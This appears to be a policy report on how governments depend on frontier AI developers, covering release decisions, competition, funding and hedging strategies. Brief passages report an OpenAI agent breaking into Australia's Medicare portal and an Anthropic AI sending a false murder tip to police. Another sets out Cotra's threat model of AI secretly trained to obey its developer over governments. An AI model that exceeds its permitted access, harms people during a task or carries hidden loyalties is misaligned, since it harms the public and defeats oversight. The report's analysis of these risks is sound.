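Developers have more freedom when they decide whether to release a model at all. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, under which it gave Mythos to chosen organisations but not to the public. Anthropic briefed senior American officials before letting outsiders use it, and later gave some government agencies access.

No law required Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos. The company had a good reason to do so, because attackers could have used the model too. But the decision also gave it some influence over which countries could strengthen their defences first. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, for example, waited longer for an offer of access than American organisations did.

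The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that by holding Mythos back, Anthropic accepted the main premise behind state control, that some models are too consequential to sell like ordinary products. Officials can then ask why a company should choose the customers. The article also cites reports that the National Security Agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If the reports are accurate, Anthropic's choice of partners helped one state against another, whatever the company intended.

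On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), saying Anthropic would release no new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

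A ministry that uses Claude keeps the models it already has, but it has no say in when the pause ends. Even a contract for the newest available model would not help, because the developer decides what becomes available. If the ministry needs something better, it can turn to OpenAI or Google. That alternative limits what Anthropic can achieve by waiting and makes waiting expensive for the company.

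Developers can defy a government more easily by withholding a model than by supplying one. The US government stopped Anthropic from serving Fable 5 within 90 minutes, but it has never forced a developer to release a model. It came closest when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, but he did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether the law would let him.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

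In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

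Australia had given OpenAI no order to refuse. Its weakness was that it did not know about the break-in, so for about three months its officials could not check for themselves what the agent had seen, warn anyone affected or look for similar break-ins elsewhere.

Existing law fits the case badly. Australia's criminal code normally requires prosecutors to prove that a person charged with breaking into a computer meant to gain access and knew they had no permission. That is difficult if an agent acted in a way its developer had not planned. Australia's rules on reporting data breaches mainly bind the organisation that holds the data, which in this case was the victim.

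Parliament could close that gap by requiring developers to report such incidents within days and fining those that don't. OpenAI would have reason to comply, because it has customers in Australia and has planned a large computing investment there. The government could also refuse to buy from the company. But investigators would need OpenAI's records of what the agent did. If the company refused to share them, Australia would probably have to ask the American authorities for help.

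The US government has had less trouble making demands. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House then declared that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," its Super Intelligence Force warned (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). The warning was credible because the government had taken two of Anthropic's models offline four months earlier. Australia could make the same demand, but it would have fewer ways to enforce it.

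### The "morally binding" commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, weeks before that warning, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment. The companies promised voluntary safeguards, tests of their own models and third-party reviews. The government imposed no new federal rules, according to *Trump, Big AI go all-in together* (Basu, 2026).

"Morally binding" means that the signatories ought to keep their word, but no court will make them. If a company skips a test, no regulator can fine it for breaking the commitment. It might lose customers' trust, and it could face lawsuits under ordinary law if it had told customers or investors that the test took place. Trump did not give up any powers, so the White House could still call incident reports compulsory a few weeks later. Foreign governments did not sign and can rely only on the companies'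 general promises.

According to VandeHei and Allen, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company are working on different versions of a system in which they would regulate themselves and perhaps each other. Competitors could be good inspectors, because they understand the technology and would gain from exposing a rival's mistakes. But they could also agree on standards that none of them finds inconvenient. In a Quinnipiac poll that Basu cites, 74 per cent of Americans said they lacked trust in AI executives.

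Some of the companies also plan to share their wealth:

- Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund. If the company were worth $2 trillion, this would be $100 billion.
- Musk has promised every American child a share in SpaceX, at a cost of about $10.5 billion.
- Sam Altman has suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI through a national investment fund, which would probably need approval from Congress.

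VandeHei and Allen compare this power to shape society with that of the 19th-century robber barons. The plans take over part of a state's work, but through gifts rather than taxes. The companies choose how much to give and can choose who receives it, and voters have no say in either decision. Altman's plan would also give Washington a financial interest in OpenAI's profits, including those from foreign ministries. A partner government in a dispute with OpenAI might then ask Washington for help when Washington owns part of the company.

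OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announced an initiative to give oversight bodies the expertise and tools to monitor how governments use AI for national security. In its principles for such work, OpenAI acknowledges that it is "not elected" and that powerful AI in any government's hands could weaken checks and balances. Parliamentary committees and inspectors need this knowledge, but if they learn it mainly from OpenAI, they may be slow to notice problems with OpenAI's own products.

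### Could a leading company overpower nations?

In all these cases, governments could turn to several developers with similar models. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that this could change quickly. The argument in Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, has four premises:

1. The leading companies are close today. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for about two years.
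2. AI will greatly speed up AI research. Better models will help build still better ones, in a feedback loop.
3. The loop will turn a small lead into a large one. A company that is a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers could soon have far more powerful models than anybody else.
4. States will need the leader's AI to defend themselves. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from other AI, whether it is used for hacking, fraud, propaganda or drone attacks. If one company's AI is far better than the rest, only that AI can provide protection against it.

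Cotra describes two ways the company could then threaten a state. It could sell its AI to the army and police after secretly training it to obey the company, which would be like filling the government with double agents. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that could threaten the American military. Either could happen without the AI escaping human control, if the wrong people controlled it.

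### Would a small lead become a large one?

The third premise follows from simple arithmetic if the second is true. Suppose one company is three months ahead and its competitor later goes through exactly the same stages. At today's pace, the leader has three months' worth of extra progress. If research becomes ten times as fast, three months are worth 30 months of progress at today's pace, although the competitor has not fallen any further behind on the calendar. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

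Cotra's argument starts from a lead of only a few months, so pointing out that rivals remain close does not answer it. A good reply has to show that research will not speed up that much, or that rivals can catch up while it does.

AI already does a growing share of the research at leading developers, and the Cairo Review mentions an Anthropic essay from June 2026 on how close models are to improving themselves without human help. But researchers need to test their ideas, and large tests take time on expensive chips, so a thousand AI researchers sharing the same data centre would not make it a thousand times as productive. New chips and power connections take months or years, however good the AI's ideas for using them. Better algorithms could get more from the chips a company already has, though nobody yet knows how much more.

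Rivals can also try to catch up by hiring the leader's staff, learning from its published work and training their own models on its models' answers. These methods work less well if the leader keeps its best model secret. They also take time, and in the example each month of delay would set a rival back by ten months of progress at today's pace.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November included a small measure to slow the feedback loop. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If research were running ten times as fast as it does today, that wait would mean giving up progress that now takes 20 weeks. A company in a close race would find this hard to keep up unless its rivals did the same.

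### Would states have to rely on the leader?

Cotra's fourth premise is most convincing for cybersecurity, where defenders already use frontier models to find flaws before attackers do. But a defence does not always need AI as good as the attacker's. An engineer can disconnect a power station's controls from the internet, and a bank can delay large transfers until a person has checked them. Such measures take time and money, so states might prefer to rely on the leader's AI even if they did not have to.

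A state that relies on a developer's model can reduce the danger by running the model on its own machines. The Defense Department did this with Claude, and Anthropic could neither change the model nor switch it off. Running the model itself would not protect the state from a hidden loyalty that the developer had trained into it beforehand. The department's lawyers raised a limited version of this danger when they warned that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update. Judge Lin saw no evidence that Anthropic would do this, but no existing test can prove that a model has no hidden loyalty.

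A company that used new weapons to defy a government would face more physical obstacles. It would need factories, materials and test sites, all of them on some state's territory. Large data centres use as much electricity as a city, so a company cannot easily hide them. A government could cut off the power, block deliveries of chips, freeze bank accounts or arrest the executives. A company that attacked through software or propaganda would not need factories, but it would still need the data centres.

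These powers help only if officials notice the danger in time and are willing to act. The US government took Fable 5 offline within hours, but Anthropic had publicly released that model. Officials might not know about a more powerful model that a company used only internally. Courts are much slower, and Judge Lin took almost six months to reach a final ruling. If the army's systems ran on the leading company's AI, cutting off the company's electricity could also disable the army. The home government's physical control is therefore most useful before it comes to depend on the company's AI.

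The Cairo Review expects Washington to act before then, first demanding information about new models, then requiring permission for some uses, and then bringing parts of the companies' work into classified programmes. Washington would take over a company only after a crisis or if the earlier steps had failed. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, also thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Linch adds that nationalisation could give the president the power that Cotra fears a chief executive might have. Segal wants a predictable balance between companies and the state, and regards the Pentagon dispute as evidence that none exists.

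Partner governments can do much less than the home government when a developer defies them. They do not control the company's headquarters, most of its chips or the courts that can bind its executives. A host country can cut off the electricity to a local data centre, but this mainly stops its own service. Even without any feedback loop, a developer could have great power over a small state that has no good replacement for its services. The developer would still have to obey the US government, so the small state would be exposed to pressure from both.

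Cotra suggests two legal requirements. The first would make companies offer any model they use internally to outside customers, so that nobody could build a secret lead. This could force a company to sell a model it considers too dangerous for the public, a risk illustrated by Anthropic's decisions to hold back Mythos and pause general releases. The second would make companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. A foreign ministry would need to know whose law the models would obey, since American and local law may conflict. Both requirements would need an independent inspector with access to the companies' internal models, but the reviews promised in September 2026 are voluntary.

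## How does the concentration of capital affect competition?

A government is less exposed to a developer if it can switch to another. The number of alternatives depends largely on money, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, raised more than $200 billion from private investors in the first half of 2026. Even so, prices are falling fast and competitors remain close behind.

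### Where the money has gone

Private investors put about $286 billion into American AI companies in 2025, more than 23 times what they put into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The real gap is probably smaller because the figures exclude China's state funds. In 2026 a few deals reached a similar scale.

| Date | Deal | Amount | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
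| February 2026 | Anthropic, private round | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, private round | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, private round | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Anthropic, public share offering | $81 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Still open in December 2026 | OpenAI, private round | $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion sought |

The three completed private rounds total $217 billion, about three-quarters of what all American AI companies raised privately in 2025.

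Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest on record, ahead of SpaceX's in June, which raised about $75 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of these (Ortutay, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, 2026), so the company received roughly $79 billion before fees. Its market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading.

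*OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (The News International, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but later lowered both figures. By 6 November it had found only about $11 billion, according to Huxiu's Chinese business report *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). Its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and about 20 per cent below plan, according to anonymous sources cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised revenue projects sales from a short period over a full year, so it can differ a lot from what the company actually earns.

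### Why training costs favour large companies

The cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At those rates, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost between $800 million and $4.3 billion in three years.

Training costs the same however many people use the model afterwards, which gives a large developer an advantage. Suppose two developers each need $5 billion to train their next model, and each charges its customers $500 a year:

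| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 million | 2 million |
| Yearly revenue | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Training bill | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Bill as a share of revenue | 10 per cent | 500 per cent |
| Bill per customer | $50 | $2,500 |

The small developer cannot charge five times as much as its competitor for a similar model. It has to find investors who will cover its losses until it has many more customers, and those investors may prefer to back the competitor, which already has many customers.

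The large developer may not be able to keep paying for training, despite its size. If its next training bill is two and a half times as high and its revenue grows by only half, the bill will rise from a tenth of its revenue to a sixth. The small developer can avoid most of the expense by adapting another developer's open-weight model. If that cost $50 million, the small developer would spend only 5 per cent of its revenue, although the product would probably do worse on the hardest tasks.

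Anthropic's earnings overtook its computing costs within two quarters. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), which examines the prospectus the company published before its share offering, reports that Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $11.6 billion, more than twice the $5.6 billion it spent on computing.

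OpenAI's early lead evidently did not keep newcomers out, since Anthropic was founded only in 2021. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus and still had $131 billion of it. By that count, Anthropic had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money to reach the front of the industry, far less than headlines about its funding suggest.

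Staying at the frontier of AI development will be more expensive. Leases and other deals oblige Anthropic to spend $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years. A new company would need to match some of that spending without Anthropic's revenue. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its AI research. If that approach works, money will buy faster research as well as larger training runs, and the companies with the most computing power will benefit first.

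### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the companies' market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each company's market share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny companies scores close to zero. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

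In a hypothetical market where four developers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. With ten developers at 10 per cent each, it would be 1,000. If the two smallest of the four merged, their combined share of 30 per cent would contribute 900 instead of 500, raising the index to 3,400. Under the American guidelines, a merger is presumed harmful if it adds more than 100 points in an already highly concentrated market.

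Real market shares are harder to find, because Google and the other large technology companies do not publish comparable revenue figures for their models. The best recent comparison is between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Huxiu puts this at about 1.7 times OpenAI's revenue, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic has about 63 per cent of their combined revenue and OpenAI 37 per cent. If they were the whole market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 5,300.

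Anthropic and OpenAI are not the whole market, so that figure is too high. If together they had 70 per cent of it, they would contribute about 2,600 points. Google would add 900 if it had the remaining 30 per cent, while dozens of small companies sharing it would add almost nothing. The market counts as highly concentrated whenever Anthropic and OpenAI together have at least 58 per cent of it, however the others divide the remainder. Below that, it depends on the other companies' shares. These estimates are rough because the two companies sell different mixes of products and may account differently for sales through cloud partners.

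The chip market is more clearly concentrated. Nvidia has over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and that share alone would add at least 3,600 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

Market leaders can still lose their position when the index is high. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had a 5.9 per cent share of usage through APIs, the connections that let other software use a model, compared with 23.9 per cent for GPT-6 at the same stage after its release. Customers who use APIs can often switch models within days, but a ministry that has trained its staff and rebuilt its software around one model cannot switch that quickly.

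### Shareholders that are also suppliers

The index also treats companies as independent, though many are not. Anthropic's investors include companies that rent it computing power, sell its models to customers and compete with it.

| Company | Financial tie to Anthropic | What else it does |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Owns 14.7 per cent | Rents it data centres, resells its models and offers its own model, Ergo |
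| Google | Owns 13.7 per cent | Supplies chips and data centres, resells its models and develops Gemini |
| Microsoft | Has agreed to buy shares | Rents it data centres and is a major shareholder in OpenAI |
| Nvidia | Agreed to buy $10 billion of shares in the offering | Sells chips to nearly every developer and publishes open-weight models |
| Broadcom | Finances $42 billion of chip rent | Designs chips with Google and OpenAI |

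The ownership figures come from Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), which adds that Amazon's share would reach 23.8 per cent if it converted all the notes it holds. Google has less room to increase its stake because a contract caps it, as Fortune (2026) reported in June.

Some investors in AI developers get part of their money back as sales to those developers. In November 2025 Nvidia and Microsoft said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft computing power that runs on Nvidia's chips. This can be a sensible way to pay for a data centre that customers need, but it can also make demand look stronger than it is, because the buyer could not have placed the order without the seller's money.

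Broadcom's arrangement is closer to a loan. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

Contracts give Amazon and Google influence over Anthropic, even though their shares generally carry no votes and a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 per cent of the voting power (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026)). Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036, and cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023 (EconoTimes'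 *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026)). Because its competitors run these marketplaces, Anthropic has good reason to stay on friendly terms with them.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, describes the same overlap of roles. This overlap may weaken competition, because Amazon gets part of Anthropic's profits and so loses less when a customer chooses Claude over Ergo. With a stake of under 15 per cent, however, Amazon would still earn more from most customers by winning them itself. The investments have also added competition by helping Anthropic become a serious alternative to OpenAI.

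OpenAI relies on a similar partner, Microsoft. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, summarises OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025, which show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft.

### State funds

Some partner governments are investors too. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led Anthropic's February round with the American investment firm Coatue. Abu Dhabi's MGX, a founding backer of Stargate, also took part, so it is funding both leading independent developers.

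Sheikh Tahnoun, who controls G42, also chairs MGX. In June 2026 MGX raised close to $50 billion for an AI investment fund. It had earlier joined the American asset manager BlackRock and others in a $40 billion deal to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator. It is also working with Nvidia and the French developer Mistral on a large data-centre campus in France.

State funds can wait longer for a profit than most private investors, so the developers they back can keep spending while making losses. State funding probably helps companies that are already large, because a fund with tens of billions to invest cannot easily spend it on start-ups. But MGX's work with Mistral shows that state money can also support a smaller competitor.

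A shareholding gives a government less security than its size might suggest. A government that owns shares in a developer earns something when the developer raises its prices, but it has no right to uninterrupted service. The June 2026 shutdown cut off customers even in countries whose state funds had invested in Anthropic. Most partner governments cannot afford such a stake.

### What competition authorities have found

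Authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have looked at these partnerships. In July 2024 they warned in a joint statement about control over chips, data and computing power, and about partnerships that large companies could use to neutralise competitors.

The US Federal Trade Commission used its powers to demand documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had gained rights to a share of revenue, some rights to be consulted, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that this could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and for other companies to get computing power and skilled people. They did not conclude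 that the partnerships broke the law.

American courts and prosecutors have dealt with AI mainly through a case about Google's search monopoly. The Justice Department at first wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, but dropped the demand in March 2025. That September, the judge banned Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app. The ban protects competitors that want to put their own assistants on phones, but it does not reduce the cost of training a model.

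In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies. It then examined the most important ones and let them all stand:

- **Amazon and Anthropic.** The CMA decided in September 2024 that it had no power to review the deal, because Anthropic's British sales and market share were too small.
- **Google and Anthropic.** In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that British merger law covers.
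- **Microsoft and OpenAI.** In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not moved from there to actual control, so there was no new merger to review.

The European Commission reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024, finding that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. In November 2025 it began to examine whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for very large platforms. The next month it opened a case about rules that kept competing AI assistants off Meta's WhatsApp.

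These decisions reflect how merger law works as much as how competitive the market is. The law tests whether one company has taken control of another, while cloud companies get much of their influence from non-voting shares, loans and long supply contracts. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times what it had been a year earlier, so the 2024 finding that it was too small for a British review may no longer hold. The CMA could still review the relationship again only if there were a new deal or Amazon's influence changed.

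### Do government agreements keep competitors out?

Agreements with governments could make it harder for new developers to enter the market in four ways: through cheap licences, reserved computing power, early access to models and official endorsement. OpenAI's terms for American public bodies are the best-documented case of cheap licences.

In 2025 OpenAI offered each federal agency ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 for a year (Morris, *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Enterprise to the U.S. Government for $1*). Anthropic soon matched the price and Google undercut it. OpenAI's new agreement, announced in September 2026, lasts 27 months, until the end of 2028. According to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), it removes a licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. State, local and tribal governments can now get the same terms, which makes about 23 million public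 employees eligible. More than one million already have access to ChatGPT through earlier agreements.

If a million people use the new licence, OpenAI gives up $180 million a year in fees, less than 0.5 per cent of its annualised revenue. A developer with annual revenue of $1 billion would lose 18 per cent of it by giving up the same amount.

An agency with 10,000 users shows what a new competitor is up against. Suppose that its usage would cost $2 million a year at the standard price:

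| | OpenAI's standard price | Price under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | $1.8 million | $0 |
| Usage | $2 million | $1 million |
| Total per year | $3.8 million | $1 million |

A competitor with the same standard prices would have to cut the agency's bill by almost three-quarters to match OpenAI's. When the agreement expires, the agency's bill could nearly quadruple, but by then the agency may be locked in and decide to pay.

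Other terms make it easier for an agency to leave a supplier. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, requires no minimum order or spending commitment, according to its announcement. An agency pays only for what it uses, so it can send half its work to another model without wasting a licence. GSA has also invited other AI companies to make offers, and says one of its aims is to increase competition.

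It is also unclear whether OpenAI is selling below cost. American courts generally treat low prices as illegal only if they are below the seller's costs and the seller is likely to recover its losses later by charging more. OpenAI as a whole loses money, but half its standard price may still cover the cost of running the model. Taxpayers benefit in the meantime, and the administration estimates that its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion so far.

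Early access and endorsement affect competition less directly. Under the same agreement, OpenAI approves every verified public body for Daybreak Blue, its service for cyber defenders, and trains staff to use it. Officials who learn to defend a network with one company's tools may find it risky to switch to another's during an emergency. The official announcement may also reassure a cautious town council that would never have tested the product itself. Washington's support for exporters may similarly reassure a foreign ministry.

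Reserved compute is the hardest of the four barriers to overcome, because a chip running one company's model cannot run another's at the same time. The Stargate sites abroad will probably serve only OpenAI's models. A host government that gives such a site scarce electricity and a quick permit may have little of either to offer the next applicant.

So far, governments can still choose among developers. Britain has agreements with three, and the US Defense Department replaced Claude with other companies' models when it wanted to. But all of those companies were large or had very rich backers. The agreements seem to leave room for competition among the few developers that can afford big discounts, but to make it harder for smaller ones to compete.

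### Falling prices and close followers

The cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. This fall suggests that the leading developers do not have a secure hold on the market, since customers would then expect prices to stay high.

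Part of this fall in price comes from better chips and algorithms, which would lower even a monopolist's costs. But a monopolist could keep much of the saving. The large share passed on to customers is therefore good evidence of competition. However, the measure tracks the price of a fixed level of ability, and someone who always wants the newest model may see little or no drop in their bill.

Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge, because any company with suitable chips can offer them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. These estimates come from general test scores, so the gap may be wider in a particular field.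 In the July 2026 tests of hacking ability, for example, an earlier Kimi model did much worse than the leading closed models.

A Google employee argued in 2023, in a leaked memo that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that would keep competitors out. For the leading companies, the changes of the past year support this. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, and Forlini reports that Google has been gaining users with its Neon model since late November.

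The newest competitors are weak evidence that anyone can enter the market. Amazon released Ergo in December 2026, but it was already one of the world's richest companies and owned a huge number of AI chips. SpaceX, which also has an AI business, had just raised $75 billion. Their arrival shows that the leading developers face competition, but also that competing with them takes a lot of money.

### Why a government may still have few suppliers

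A market can have falling prices and many competitors while a particular government trusts only two or three of them. A person who wants help with a letter can choose any model, but a ministry that handles tax files may require security certification, local hosting, support in the national language and a supplier that will still exist in five years. It may also rule out Chinese companies.

Suppose ten developers each have a tenth of the general market, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 1,000. A ministry rejects four because they are Chinese and three more because they lack the security certificates it needs. If it divides its work equally among the remaining three, the index for its purchases is about 3,300. Competition among all ten may still keep prices down, because the three know roughly what a model should cost. But if one of the three withdraws, the ministry has no fourth supplier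 to replace it.

If the three suppliers are all American, one government can order them all to stop. Counting companies with the same home government as a single supplier would then give a concentration index of 10,000, the same as for a monopoly. Buying from both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore protects a customer well against a price rise or a bankruptcy, but much less against an order from the US government.

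Excluding Chinese models also increases the lag a ministry has to accept if it wants an open-weight model. By Raschka's estimates, the lag is about six months if the ministry insists on an American model, instead of three. The extra three months hardly matter for drafting letters, but they could matter a great deal for finding flaws in software before attackers do.

Ergo still gives governments that distrust both Chinese developers and foreign-run services a model they can run themselves.

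### What happens if a developer fails

So much borrowed and invested money also creates the opposite danger, that a developer a government depends on could run short of cash. According to Huxiu, OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80 per cent more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. Landymore (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI's operating loss in the last quarter was $13.5 billion, more than all of Anthropic's operating losses since Anthropic was founded.

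OpenAI is not about to go bankrupt, though. A source told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last almost three years at the 2026 rate without new investment.

Anthropic is in a stronger position today but has committed to spend more. Its $900 billion in commitments is more than thirteen times its annualised revenue for the third quarter. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, which the company can pay for now because it had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share offering. Tully examined seven of its largest contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 per cent of that total, about $441 billion, and would owe it even if customers left and the data centres stood idle.

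Falling prices make such contracts riskier. A developer that earns less per task has to sell many more tasks to earn the same revenue, while its payments for computing power stay fixed. Demand for Anthropic's models has so far grown enough to offset lower prices, but OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn suggests that a developer cannot count on such growth every quarter.

Trouble at one developer could spread to others, because they share investors and suppliers. On the day after the report about OpenAI's revenue, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centres, fell 12 per cent and Nvidia's fell 8 per cent. Nvidia was also under pressure from a Senate hearing the day before, so OpenAI was probably not the only cause. If investors lost confidence in the whole industry, a ministry's main supplier and its backup might cut services at the same time.

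A failing developer would probably keep its models running at first, because American bankruptcy law lets a company operate while it reorganises, and paying customers are among its most valuable assets. The law also lets it abandon contracts that lose money, which could include a discounted licence for a foreign ministry. The ministry could claim damages, but it would have to share whatever was left with other creditors, and it would have no copy of the model to use instead.

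Another technology company might buy the developer instead. The service would continue, but the ministry would have one fewer supplier. In the earlier estimate, with Google holding 30 per cent of the market and OpenAI about 26 per cent, Google's purchase of OpenAI would raise the index from about 3,500 to nearly 5,100. Competition authorities would normally oppose such a merger. They might allow it if OpenAI would otherwise close and no buyer less harmful to competition could be found.

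A developer that is short of money will most likely cut its least profitable projects first, which may include a foreign data centre. OpenAI shelved Stargate UK while it still had tens of billions of dollars, so a partner government can lose a project long before the company is at risk of failing.

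## What can partner governments do to limit their dependence?

Partner governments cannot become fully independent of foreign AI, because even one that trained its own models would need foreign chips. But they can make an interruption less likely, reduce the harm it causes, or find a replacement sooner. These aims need different measures. A promise from Washington might make a cutoff less likely, but it would not help a ministry whose model had already stopped working. That ministry could keep working if it had a spare model in a government data centre.

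### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several measures, so that if one fails, another can make up for it. A government would negotiate access to frontier models, run some models on machines it controls, keep open-weight models in reserve and share capacity with other countries. It would also train people and keep spending on ordinary computer security. They leave out training a frontier model because they think no country except the United States and China has a credible path to doing so.

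| Measure | What it mainly protects against | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantee from Washington | Export orders | Concessions on trade or foreign policy |
| Contract terms with the developer | Price rises, retired models, a difficult exit | Possibly a higher price |
| Running models at home | Foreign demands for data, broken connections | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
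| Several suppliers | One developer failing or withdrawing | Extra testing and software work |
| Open-weight reserve | Losing every closed model | A few million dollars for chips to run one large model |
| Domestic developer | Foreign orders, neglect of local languages | Under $10 million to adapt a model, billions to compete at the frontier |
| Public investment fund | A long-term lack of domestic suppliers | £500 million in Britain |
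| Capacity shared between countries | Projects too expensive for one country | Billions of dollars for a large site, split between members |

Song and colleagues, writing for the Tony Blair Institute, give first priority to access to frontier models and second priority to using them widely. They worry more about governments using too little AI than about governments losing access to it. Their paper came out five months before the order of June 2026, so its confidence in negotiated access had not yet been seriously tested. They also thank staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft for their advice, though neither this nor the timing makes the paper wrong.

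A month after the order, Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford HAI recommended "calibrating interdependence", which means accepting some dependence and paying for whatever gives the country more choices. Their main example is open-weight models. They do not rank the options or estimate their costs, so Woodward and Rogoyski are more useful to a finance ministry, even though their figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

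All three groups advise most governments against trying to match the leading developers. They differ mainly on how much a government should spend to protect itself against a cutoff that may never happen.

### Access guarantees and notice periods

Only the US government can promise not to issue another order like the one of June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to ask it for published criteria for restricting a model, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access stops. They compare these commitments with the assurances countries seek for supplies of energy and weapons.

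Song and colleagues instead suggest multi-year agreements with the developers that guarantee stable prices, emergency access, uninterrupted service and a minimum amount of computing power for important sectors. Such an agreement could stop a developer from dropping a small country for a more profitable one, but the developer would still have to obey American law. A government that fears both risks therefore needs promises from Washington as well as the company.

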